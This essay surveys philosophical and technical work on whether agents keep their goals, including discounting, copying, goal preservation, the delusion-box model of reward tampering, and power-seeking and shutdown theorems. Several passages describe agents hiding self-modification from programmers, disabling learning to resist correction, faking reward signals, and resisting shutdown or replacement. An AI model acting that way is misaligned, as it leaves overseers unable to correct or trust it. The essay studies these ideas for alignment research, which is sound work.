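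The agent still treats day 0 as special. It has not become an exponential discounter, and its day-0 ranking gives it no reason to. On day 0 it would wait a day only for a payment more than twice as large. On day 10 it would wait a day for an increase of more than 9.1 per cent, and on day 100 for an increase of more than about 1 per cent. It becomes more patient about one-day delays as it gets older, although its ranking of any two dated payments never changes.

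The result also depends on when the agent becomes able to change itself. A twin that made the same change on day 10 would take the 100 that day. Both agents would then be stable, and neither would have a reason to adopt the other's values.

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI might delay the change or never make it. It might not want its programmers to know that it can modify itself. If it is racing to claim distant parts of an expanding universe, it would permanently lose resources by delaying even a few nanoseconds. Or it might leave its utility function alone and weaken its later self, so that the later self defers to plans made by a more capable mind. The new formula also needs a clock, which relativity complicates. A copy that travelled to another star at high speed would return younger than the agent that stayed behind, so the two might disagree about what to do next.

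None of these reasons makes the original formula stable. They either prevent the agent from changing it or make the change take more effort than it is worth at the time. If the change is safe and takes little effort, an agent that reflects will stop discounting hyperbolically from whatever the current moment is and will discount from a fixed date instead.

### Preferring pain to be over

Most people would rather have had a painful four-hour operation yesterday than face a painful two-hour one tomorrow. Dougherty (2015) argues in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* that people can have this preference even though nobody can change the past. In one example, a patient wakes up with amnesia after a hospital has mixed up its records. She can't affect whether she has already had her operation, but she can hope that she has.

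This bias towards the future seems harmless for the same reason, but Dougherty's *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (2011) describes how it can lead to a sure loss when a person also dislikes risk. On Monday, a patient learns that she is equally likely to have either of two courses of surgery. Whichever she has, she will not remember it for several days. A doctor will offer her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, each of which changes how much pain she feels on Thursday.

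| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Pain on Tuesday | 4 hours | None |
| Pain on Thursday | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Effect of Monday's pill | 29 minutes less | 31 minutes more |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill | 30 minutes more | 30 minutes less |
| Effect of both pills | 1 minute more | 1 minute more |

On Monday the early course is the worse outcome, because it involves five hours of pain and the other course involves three. Monday's pill cuts the difference by an hour and adds only one minute to the average, so the patient takes it as insurance. On Wednesday she no longer minds any pain she may have felt on Tuesday. The early course is now the better outcome, because it leaves her with much less pain to come. Wednesday's pill narrows this difference without changing the average, so she takes that too. Having taken both pills, she is certain to suffer one minute more pain than if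 she had taken neither.

Knowing all this in advance doesn't help her, because on each day she prefers to take the pill on offer, whether or not she takes the other one. Dougherty concludes that at least one of four things must be true: a rational person can be open to this kind of loss, it is irrational to prefer pain to be past, it is irrational to dislike risk in this way, or it is irrational to have both attitudes together. He finds no decisive reason to choose between them.

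One reply is that the patient's only problem is that she cannot commit herself in advance. If she could commit on Monday to refusing Wednesday's pill, she would avoid the loss. Dougherty answers that this defence would also excuse people with circular preferences, who could escape a money pump by committing themselves in the same way.

Another reply is that rationality governs a person's preferences at one time, not across time. The philosopher Brian Hedden calls the view behind this reply time-slice rationality, and DiGiovanni defends it in *Against dynamic consistency*. The view denies that "you" are a single decision-maker across different times. Someone who is a liberal at twenty and a conservative at fifty, for example, need not be irrational at either age. Dougherty thinks the patient is different because she endorses both of her conflicting preferences throughout. On Monday she already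 thinks it right to care less about Tuesday's pain once it is over.

Even if this view is right, the bias is not reflectively stable. Suppose Monday's patient and Wednesday's patient are as separate as two strangers. Monday's patient still has preferences about what happens on Thursday, and she can see that Wednesday's patient will act against them. She would remove the bias from Wednesday's patient if she could, even if having the bias is rational at each moment.

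She would rewrite her preferences so that on Wednesday she still cared about Tuesday's pain. She would then take Monday's pill and refuse Wednesday's, which is what she wants on Monday. But she would have no reason to start caring about pain from before Monday, so her bias would survive with a fixed cutoff at the day she changed herself.

If she did not mind risk and wanted only to minimise her expected pain, she would refuse Monday's pill and be indifferent to Wednesday's. Past pain would add the same amount to every option in each case, so ignoring it would never change her choice. She would then have no practical reason to remove the bias.

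### What an egoist would write into its copies

Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared the person to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies, and the next brother, who has different favourites, takes over. The eldest can set up a trust that his successors can't alter, or be especially generous to his favourites while he can. Copying a person raises a similar problem, except that the successors exist at the same time.

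In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how one could build selfishness into an agent. In the discussion of his essay, he imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before being copied, the egoist regards both copies as its future self, so it wants the chooser to pick the two units. But the chooser will also be an egoist that cares only about itself, so it will take the one unit. The original therefore has a reason to change its values before being copied.

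The values a selfish agent would give its two copies depend on whom it counts as itself. If it cares equally about both, it will make each of them care equally about everyone descended from the agent that existed just before the copying. The copies would not be altruists, since they would still do nothing for a stranger. If the original cares only about the copy that keeps its present body, it will make the other copy care only about that one too. If it thinks that neither copy will be itself, it may not care what values they have.

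In each of the first two cases, the original replaces "me" with a description that picks out the same people whoever uses it. A commenter on Dai's essay compares a reference to oneself to a number that gives the position of data in a computer's files. The same number on another computer leads to different data. Similarly, when an egoist's values are copied, "me" in the copy refers to the copy.

The commenter also points out that an agent can consistently care about one particular individual without being that individual. A machine could be copied any number of times without conflict between the copies if they all served the same person. Favouritism towards one person, even extreme favouritism, can therefore survive reflection as long as the agent and its successors agree on who that person is.

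Dai considers three designs for a selfish agent. The first values its own perceptions, as AIXI does. The second has a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of the agent. The third starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. Dai says that only the second is reflectively consistent. The other two would refuse to pay the $10 in the predictor's coin-toss game, so they would want to change themselves beforehand. But people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so the consistent design does not explain human selfishness.

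According to Dai, an AI with the third design would freeze its current values. People might instead decide that letting observations narrow their concern had been a mistake, and try to undo the change. If they went back to before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't know whether people should freeze their selfish values, undo them or keep them unchanged.

The usual test for stability is whether an agent's current values favour keeping them. By that test, an agent that is already selfish should freeze its values, because undoing them would benefit others at its own expense. As with discounting, the timing of the change matters greatly. If the egoist's copies can rewrite themselves only after they have separated, each will write a description of itself alone into its values. They will then be stable egoists with permanently opposed goals, whereas a change made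 before they separated would have made them allies.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai says that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, and that updateless decision theory avoids the problem by implicitly assuming that agents don't have them. Demski and colleagues' theorems for updateless agents may be neutral between valuing paperclips and valuing happiness, but if Dai is right, they apply only after someone has replaced "me" and "now" in the agent's values with fixed descriptions.

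### Rules about one's own acts

Many people think they should not lie even to prevent others from telling several lies. This rule refers to the person who follows it, so philosophers call it agent-relative. It differs from the goal of reducing the number of lies, which gives everyone the same aim.

Suppose a machine raises money for a hospital and follows a rule about lying that takes priority over raising money. It is designing its successor. An honest successor would raise 100 and a dishonest one 130. The machine's choice depends on its exact rule.

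| Rule | Would it tell one lie to prevent five by others? | Would it build the dishonest successor? |
|---|---|---|
| I do not lie | No | Yes |
| I do not lie or build anything that will | No | No |
| Let there be fewer lies | Yes | Only if this led to fewer lies overall |

The machine in the first row can build the dishonest successor without lying. Its rule covers only its own lies, not its successor's, so the extra 30 for the hospital is enough reason to build that successor. The machine follows its rule until it hands over its work to the successor, which does not follow the rule. This rule is not stable on Yudkowsky's broad definition, which also covers successors.

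The rule may not even survive in the machine itself, because deleting a line of one's own code is not a lie. If the rule covers only what the machine is asserting now, it gives the machine no reason to stay honest tomorrow, and the machine will delete the rule if that would raise more money. A rule covering everything the machine ever asserts would give it such a reason. But if the machine tried to tell as few lies as possible over its lifetime, it would lie today to avoid telling five lies tomorrow, which the original rule forbids.

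The rule in the second row avoids both results if it treats editing oneself as a kind of building. But an honest successor with no rule about building could still build a liar, so the machine must require its successors to follow the whole rule, including the part about what they build. What began as a rule about the machine itself then applies to all its descendants.

Such a rule is also difficult to apply. No designer can be certain that a complex successor will never lie, so a rule that forbids even the slightest risk prevents the machine from building one. If the rule allows a small risk, someone has to decide how small. The machine must also decide what counts as building. It's unclear whether publishing an algorithm counts if someone else later puts it into a dishonest machine. The narrow rule "I do not lie" avoids these questions, but it applies only to the machine that holds it.

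A wish for fewer lies has no such trouble with successors, since it gives them all the same aim, but the machine might still decide not to pass it on unchanged. Abram Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* distinguishes the rules an agent uses from the rules it would endorse, and illustrates the difference with Yudkowsky's joke that the rules tell us to judge acts by their results, good people follow rules, and having a good character works best. Someone who judges acts by their results would choose to cultivate a good character, a person of good character would choose to follow rules, and someone who follows rules would go back to judging acts by their results. If each of them could rewrite themselves, they would cycle through the three views forever.

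Demski accepts that agents, like Gandhi, will protect their values from arbitrary changes, but he denies that an agent must consider its own utility function the best one to have. For instance, a machine whose goal is fewer lies might find that it often misjudges when a lie would prevent others. It would then have a good reason to build a successor that never lies, even when a lie really would prevent five more.

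## Does having a goal give a reason to keep it?

If a machine wants there to be fewer lies, and builds a successor that never lies because it expects this to reduce lying, it is still serving its original goal. It judges the change by the values it has when deciding, just as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. Three philosophers have recently denied that rationality requires an agent to judge changes this way. They argue that an agent can simply drop a goal without making a mistake, even if it foresees that it will then never achieve that goal.

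### The case for keeping a goal

Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent will usually try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later self still has them. Bostrom's exceptions, such as changing a goal to win others' trust or to become more compassionate, follow from the same reasoning, because in each case the change serves a goal the agent has now.

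In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes a case in which an agent can't pursue its goal without losing it. Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent, has two buttons. The left button makes her want only to press the right one as often as possible, and the right button makes her want only to press the left one as often as possible. She now wants to press the left one. If she protects this goal by not pressing the left button, she will never achieve any of it. If she presses it, she will want to press the right button, and pressing that will make her want to press the left one again. In ten presses, she will press the left button five times.

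Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help with most people's goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Preserving a goal also takes resources. Suppose a machine will make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and none if it loses it, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it will lose it. Removing that risk would gain the machine 10,000 paperclips on average. If the necessary checks would use up enough wire to make more than 10,000 paperclips, it should accept the risk.

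All these exceptions concern how much an agent gains by keeping its goal, not whether it should care about that gain.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether having a goal gives an agent a reason to keep it. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom's claim covers agents with almost any final goal, however strange, so they can rely only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues ask whether an agent that drops a goal violates means-rationality.

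Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night, she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. Nobody offered her cake on Monday while she still had the goal, so she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time.

The argument resembles a common view about the demand to take the means to one's ends. A student who wants to become a doctor but refuses to study chemistry is in conflict with herself. She can end the conflict by studying chemistry or by giving up medicine, and on this view both satisfy the demand equally well.

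Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal is usually rational, because it usually helps an agent achieve that goal. They deny only that dropping the goal is irrational, and they don't predict that AIs will drop their goals. An agent may also have other reasons to keep a goal. Gandhi, for example, believes that murder is wrong, which gives him a reason not to become a murderer whatever means-rationality requires. But a claim about all intelligent agents can't rely on such reasons, because some agents may have no moral beliefs.

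This makes Gandhi a less helpful example than he first appears. Most people agree with him about murder, so they would want him to refuse the pill even if they saw no value in goal preservation in general. Ronya is a poor example too, because people who want cake tomorrow usually want it only if they still feel like eating it then. If Ronya's desire has that condition, losing the desire overnight isn't bad by her own standards, and her case can't show that she may drop a goal that lacks the condition.

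### Marian's wall

One critic adapted another of the article's examples to avoid this difficulty. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this, but she doesn't press the button.

The reasoning about Ronya implies that Marian is never irrational. On the first day she wants the wall to be blue and paints half of it. On the second day she stops, but by then she no longer wants it to be blue. The critic answers that her error comes earlier, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one without pressing the button, but she still doesn't press it.

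Southan and colleagues call this the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to get rid of the means to one's goal. If Marian threw away her only brush on the first evening and still wanted to paint the next morning, she would have made a mistake. But they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself. If Marian loses her goal, she will no longer want the wall to be blue when it is left half white, so she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

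The critic replies that Marian's rationality depends on whether she takes the necessary means to her goal while she has it, and pressing the button is one of them. It does not depend on whether she achieves the goal. She would be rational if she did everything right and the rain washed off her paint, but irrational if she did nothing and a neighbour painted the wall for her.

This reply seems right, and another case supports it. A dying woman wants her savings to go to her niece and must sign a will today. If she doesn't sign, the niece will lose the money only after the woman has died and no longer has any goals. Refusing to sign would still be a failure to take the means to her end. Southan and colleagues could call her irrational, because their exception covers only goals and a will is not a goal. But their reason for the exception, that the goal fails only once the person no longer has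 it, applies to her as much as to Marian. They could answer that Marian gave up her goal and the woman never did, but they would then need to explain why giving up a goal excuses the failure if dying doesn't.

Their best answer may depend on what a goal is. Rhys Southan has described a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. People often drop intentions without seeming irrational. Someone who intends to paint a wall blue on Saturday can change her mind on Friday without having to show that this will lead to more blue walls. One reader objected that a goal without any desire is hardly a goal. An employee who told her boss that she had the goal of finishing a report, but did not care whether she finished it, would mislead him. If Marian prefers a future with a blue wall to one without it, not pressing the button goes against her preference, whatever she intends.

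### Present values or future values

Two ways of scoring the future make the disagreement more precise. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, V₀ the values an agent has when it decides, and Vₜ the values it will have at time t. The agent could try to maximise the expected value of either

Σ V₀(sₜ) or Σ Vₜ(sₜ).

The first sum uses the agent's present values to score every future state, while the second uses whatever values the agent will have when each state comes about.

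In Marian's case, suppose only the finished wall counts and there is a 10 per cent chance that rain will ruin it. She can keep her goal, let it lapse, or replace it with the goal of having a wall of any colour. The last row shows what happens if she keeps her goal and then stays in bed.

| | Scored by her present values | Scored by her later values | Does she neglect a goal she still has? |
|---|---|---|---|
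| She presses the button and paints | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| She lets her goal lapse | 0 | 0 | No |
| She switches to wanting a wall of any colour | 0 | 1 | No |
| She presses the button and stays in bed | 0 | 0 | Yes |

If Marian uses her present values, she will press the button and paint. If she uses her later values, she will switch to the easy goal, because the wall will certainly have some colour. The last column shows the test that Southan and colleagues apply, which rules out staying in bed but does not favour any of the other three options.

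Southan and colleagues claim only that Marian violates no requirement when she lets her goal lapse. Some readers thought the agent must look only one step ahead. Such an agent would be indifferent between two ways of making ten paperclips today, even if one would also change its goal to baking cakes and so lead to ten paperclips over ten days instead of 100. But Marian can see both days. Other readers thought the agent must be using its later values, but Marian's reason for letting her goal lapse is not that the result will satisfy her.

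The dispute largely disappears if we ask what Marian's utility function covers. If it is higher for futures in which the wall is blue, leaving the button alone lowers her expected utility at the moment she decides, regardless of when the failure occurs. If she doesn't mind failing at a goal she has already dropped, her utility function was closer to "I never neglect a goal I have" than to "the wall is blue". An agent with that function would not object to losing any particular goal, so its particular goals would not be reflectively stable.

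The bare idea of taking means to ends doesn't rule out an agent like this, so the timing problem is a good objection to claims about all rational agents. It is much weaker against Omohundro, who had in mind agents that maximise a utility function over outcomes. Such an agent's existing preferences give it a reason to keep its goal, so it needs no extra rule in favour of keeping goals.

Whether real machines will be like this is an empirical question. One researcher argued in the discussion of the article that they probably will, because people mostly judge the future by their present values and developers have no good plan for building very useful machines that don't do the same. The authors found this plausible but pointed out that it gives up some generality, since Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a mind quite unlike any we know.

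### Three ways to plan for a changed self

Everitt and colleagues studied hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents. The agents differ in which values they use to score the future and in whether they foresee that changed values will lead to different choices.

| Design | Which values score the future? | Whose choices does the agent predict? | What would Marian do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those of its later self | Either will give the same result | Switch to an easy goal |
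| Ignorant | Its present values | Those of its present self | Perhaps leave the button alone |
| Realistic | Its present values | Those of its later self | Press the button |

An ignorant Marian cares about the blue wall as much as a realistic Marian does, but she assumes that she will still act on her present values tomorrow. She therefore predicts that she will finish painting whether or not she presses the button, and may well ignore it. So scoring the future by present values is not enough to preserve a goal. The agent must also understand that its later behaviour depends on the values it will have then.

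The earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* covers agents that change themselves only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues observe that it also holds for ignorant agents. Requiring a strict improvement protects these agents' goals only because the goals stay the same unless the agents act. The same requirement would work against Marian's goal, because she has to make an effort to keep it, and if she were ignorant she would see nothing to gain from that effort.

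The proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. Suppose a chess program plays as well as possible by its original utility function, and can install a new version of itself that plays identically except in one rare position, where it throws away a win. The program gives every possible observation some positive probability, so it expects to win slightly less often with the new version and will not install it. If its next version also plays as well as possible, the same reasoning applies to the version after that, and so on.

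The guarantee covers only situations that can arise if the agent follows its plan, so the program might install a version that plays terribly from positions it will never reach. It may also make harmless changes, such as rewriting itself to choose the same moves faster. Everitt and colleagues regard allowing such changes as an advantage over a ban on self-modification, which would rule out useful changes along with dangerous ones.

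The theorem doesn't resolve the timing problem, because it doesn't show that a rational agent must score the future by its present values. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, which is also what their realistic agents maximise, and they call it "nearly tautological" that such agents perform well. A hedonistic agent could plan just as well, and it would use that skill to replace its goal.

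Realistic agents also keep goals that their designers would like them to lose. If a designer makes a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist correction. The same problem affects a machine that is supposed to improve its utility function as it learns what people want. Suppose a household robot starts with the goal of clearing every piece of paper off the desk, and its owner's complaints are meant to refine this goal. The robot can foresee that after a few complaints it will leave some papers where they are. That outcome is worse by its present goal, so a realistic robot would turn off its own learning. It would have no reason to do so if its goal from the beginning were to do whatever its owner wanted, because complaints would then be evidence about how to achieve that goal.

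Exploration raises a similar difficulty. Designers often make a learning program occasionally try random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Each random action usually lowers the program's expected utility by its own estimate. A realistic program may therefore remove the part of itself that makes it explore, and keep pursuing the same goal with a worse understanding of how to achieve it.

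### Goals about what an agent observes

An agent can keep its utility function unchanged and still do nothing its designers wanted. For example, a chess program could leave its goal alone but alter the game software to always report a win. If the program's utility depends only on those reports, cheating serves its original goal very well. The theorem about realistic agents does not cover this case.

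Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), modelled this possibility with a "delusion box". The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. They considered four kinds of agent, all based on AIXI and able to learn about their surroundings. They presented most of their results as informal arguments, not theorems.

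The first kind, a reinforcement-learning agent, tries to maximise a reward signal that arrives with its observations. It can set the box to deliver the top reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it would otherwise earn 0.5 on average, and isn't sure that the box exists. Even if it expects to earn nothing from trying to use a box that isn't there, and the maximum from ignoring one that isn't there, it should use the box once its probability p of existing satisfies

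p > 0.5p + (1 − p),

which means that p must be greater than 2/3. By exploring, the agent can become as confident as this requires.

A goal-seeking agent tries to bring about a particular series of observations, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box could produce those observations in three steps and the agent would need ten without it, success is worth 1/8 with the box and 1/1,024 otherwise. The agent should use the box even if it thinks the box has only a 1 in 100 chance of working. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, will use the box to feed itself completely predictable observations, such as an endless row of zeros.

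A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as it can. Once it knows about the box, it learns nothing more from watching signals it chose itself. The world outside can still surprise it, so Ring and Orseau argue that it will not keep using the box.

Of the other three agents, the reinforcement-learning agent needs the box to fake only its reward, and can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which leaves them blind to the outside world. This conflicts with any need to watch for threats. The box makes survival a larger concern for all three.

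Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best model for a general artificial intelligence. Their argument gives some reason to think that such an agent would do what its designers specified. It doesn't show that knowledge-seeking is more stable than other goals, because the box doesn't change any of the four agents' utility functions.

Goals differ in whether an agent can achieve them by controlling its own observations. If Marian wanted to see a blue wall, she could put on blue glasses instead of painting it, but the glasses wouldn't help if she wanted the wall to be blue. Similarly, an agent that wants real paperclips would gain nothing by showing itself pictures of them, as long as its utility depends on its best account of the world and not directly on what it sees.

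The theorem in *Model-based Utility Functions* implies that such an agent would not swap its goal for one that the box could satisfy, or change how it discounts the future. The theorem applies whatever the goal is about, so an agent that wants high rewards would keep its goal, as would one that wants real paperclips.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow asks how often agents would keep their goals if nobody had chosen those goals for them. He describes Sia's desires by a function D that gives each possible world a number, higher for worlds that satisfy her better. A world here includes the whole of history, so Sia can care about what she does and what happens to her as well as about the final result. Since we know nothing about her desires, he treats the numbers as random and makes three assumptions about them:

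- Every world has the same expected number, μ.
- For each world, the number is as likely to be at least a given amount above μ as at least that amount below it.
- The number for one world gives no information about the number for any other.

Now suppose Sia can either keep her desires or change them, and will then choose between two prizes, a and b. If she changes them, her new desires will make her choose a. Assume for now that she cares only about which prize she gets. Half of all possible desires favour a, and if Sia has one of these she is indifferent, since she will get a either way. The other half favour b, and if she has one of those she prefers to keep her desires, so in neither case does she have a reason to change.

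Sia might also care about whether her desires change. She then compares three worlds: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. She can pick the better of the first two if she keeps her desires, but gets the third if she changes them. She is therefore comparing the larger of two random numbers with a single random number, which favours keeping her desires.

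Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires, but he doesn't give an exact figure. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 2/3. If there are ten prizes instead of two, and her new desires would still make her choose a, the probability rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The bias arises because there is a choice of prizes, and by keeping her desires Sia leaves that choice to someone who shares them. If only one prize were available, she would get it whether or not she kept her desires, and random desires would be just as likely to favour changing as keeping. Gallow expects the bias to appear in many other decisions, but he does not estimate how common they are, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

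Gallow also finds a bias towards acts with predictable results. An act with one certain result can score very high or very low, depending on how much Sia likes that result. An act with many possible results scores the average of many random numbers, which tends to fall near the middle, so it is less often the best option. Gallow suggests that becoming more intelligent would usually make the future harder to predict, because Sia could not foresee what she would choose afterwards. If so, randomly chosen desires would be slightly biased against taking Land's pill, even if the pill posed no danger to the desires themselves.

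Readers of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to the third assumption because similar worlds share many features, so an agent that likes one will probably like the other. Someone who loves a world with a thousand paperclips, for example, is unlikely to hate a world with a thousand and one. One commenter thought real agents violate the assumption very strongly.

The objection is a good one, but its effect depends on which worlds Sia regards as similar. These are the results for the choice between two prizes:

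| What Sia's desires mostly depend on | Probability that she keeps them |
|---|---|
| Each world separately, with no connection between them | 2/3 |
| Which prize she gets | About 3/4 |
| Whether her desires change | About 1/2 |

In the second row, Sia keeps her desires whenever she favours b, which is half the time. When she favours a, the prize is the same either way, so her choice depends on a slight preference for or against the change itself. Each is equally likely, so she keeps her desires three quarters of the time overall. In the last row, she hardly cares about the prizes, and random desires are as likely to be for the change as against it. Goals about the outside world, such as making paperclips, resemble the second row, so the objection makes the bias stronger for those goals.

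Another commenter would replace the random goals with the mix of goals that developers' training methods produce. When critics questioned his probabilities, Gallow replied that he had looked for the most natural choice to be fair to Bostrom, and he asked what they would use instead. Training could easily give a machine desires that random sampling would almost never produce. For example, if developers rewarded a machine for accepting correction, it might come to care more about accepting changes than about either prize, and then it would let them change its desires nearly every time.

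## Must a stable agent want to survive?

An agent with a reason to keep its goal may still have no reason to survive, because another agent can pursue that goal in its place.

Suppose a machine makes a million paperclips a year, and its owner plans to scrap it and install a newer model that makes two million. Whether the machine objects depends on its exact goal.

| Final goal | Would it accept the replacement? | Would it accept a different goal in order to keep running? |
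|---|---|---|
| Let there be as many paperclips as possible | Yes | Only if this led to more paperclips |
| Let this machine make as many paperclips as possible | No | Only if it would then make more paperclips |
| Let this machine keep running | No | Yes |

The first two goals are equally stable. If the first machine adopted the second goal, it would resist the replacement, and the world would have a million fewer paperclips a year. If the second machine adopted the first goal, it would let its owner scrap it and would make no more paperclips itself. So each machine prefers the goal it has. The third machine would usually keep its goal too, since caring about survival helps it survive. But if inspectors scrapped every machine that cared about its own survival, the third machine would rewrite itself to want something else.

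### Whether valuing requires a life

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand argued that nothing can have values unless its own existence is at stake. Moen (2012) points out in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* that people want most things at least partly for the sake of something else. Rand thought these chains of reasons must end somewhere, and that for living things they end in life itself. She imagined a robot that nothing could damage or destroy. It would have nothing to gain or lose, so she concluded it could not value anything.

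The philosopher Robert Nozick replied to Rand in 1971. According to *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a blog post defending Rand, he asked whether someone could program a machine to value outcomes that don't affect it. For example, Rand's robot might prefer a world with more paperclips, even though paperclips do it no good.

A follower of Rand could answer that nothing matters to the robot, so it only behaves as if it had values. But reflective stability concerns what an agent would choose. If the robot consistently chose more paperclips and refused all offers to reprogram it, its goal would be stable whether or not anything mattered to it.

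Even if only living things could have values, they would not have to value life for its own sake. A woman who wants to finish writing a novel must stay alive until then, but she may care about those years only because of the book. Survival would then be a means to her goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom think it is for most agents.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied agents that move between states, receive a numerical reward in each, and act to maximise their total reward, with later rewards discounted.

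For example, suppose a machine can either shut down for good, or stay on and settle in a workshop or a library. It cares only about which of these three states it ends up in, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

| Reward for being off | Reward for the workshop | Reward for the library | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
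| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best for four of the six reward functions. If the machine had nine places to go instead of two, staying on would be best for nine in ten reward functions.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as, roughly, the reward it could go on to get by choosing as well as possible, averaged over all the reward functions it might have. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, the machine's power is 1/2 once it is off and 2/3 while it is on, because while on it can choose the better of two random rewards.

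The general theorem compares each reward function with all the others made by reshuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the possible futures after staying on include a copy of the possible futures after shutting down, and the agent can reach each set only by making the corresponding choice. Then at least as many of these functions favour staying on as favour shutting down, however much the agent discounts the future.

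*The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that this result covers most reward functions, but not all. Two of the six functions in the table favour shutting down, and an agent with either one could be stable. Turner and colleagues also warn that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward at all.

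The example also assumes that nobody carries on the machine's work after it shuts down. Suppose instead that shutting down starts a new machine that has the same reward function and can choose between the workshop and the library. The old machine then has no reason to prefer staying on, because the new one will make the same choice. Most goals are more likely to be achieved if an agent that shares them remains able to act on them, but that agent need not be the original one.

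### Survival as a wider choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that agents collect rewards step by step. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose from. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, whatever will happen without it. If a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, it has every option a destroyed agent has, and usually more.

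Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly chosen utility function is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could make any outcome slightly more likely, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

However, a surviving agent can't always reproduce what would happen without it. If people fear a machine enough to start a war over it, the machine can't bring about peace by doing nothing. Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change. Survival is a good means to a goal only if the agent will still pursue that goal. If Gandhi knew that kidnappers were about to force the murder pill on him, he might prefer to die first.

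Many choices don't simply give an agent more options or fewer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes have utility 1 and one has 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
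| One outcome has utility 1 and three have 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what most agents will choose. If a machine could stay on only by giving up some of its abilities, its choice might depend on its goal in the same way.

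He thinks predictions are more reliable for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it liked. They are less reliable in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet life.

### Objections to counting

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that developers could reverse Turner and colleagues' result by changing what happens at shutdown. Suppose they replaced the off state in the example with "Dreamland", ten connected states in which the machine harmlessly counts sheep and that it can never leave. Ten of the twelve places the machine could end up are now in Dreamland. If every ordering of the rewards is equally likely, the machine will choose Dreamland five times out of six.

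One could reply that an intelligent machine would see that the ten dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds this plausible, but accepting it means giving up the assumption that we can learn what agents are likely to want by reshuffling rewards. The result depends on how a theorist divides up the outcomes, as with circular preferences.

Thorstad also doubts that we learn much about an agent by reshuffling its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to these outcomes would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would allow many more such swaps. But the possibility of these swaps doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

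Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They assume training determines an agent's rewards only in situations it has met, and that all the reward functions consistent with its training are equally likely. Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it could shut down. For any reward function that favours shutting down, we can swap the reward it gives for being off with the reward it gives for a state the agent can keep revisiting. The resulting function favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough.

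In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad answers that training also affects behaviour in new situations. A system that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. He adds that an agent that cares about people's welfare may infer from an urgent shutdown request that its plan would hurt them, and so decide to stop.

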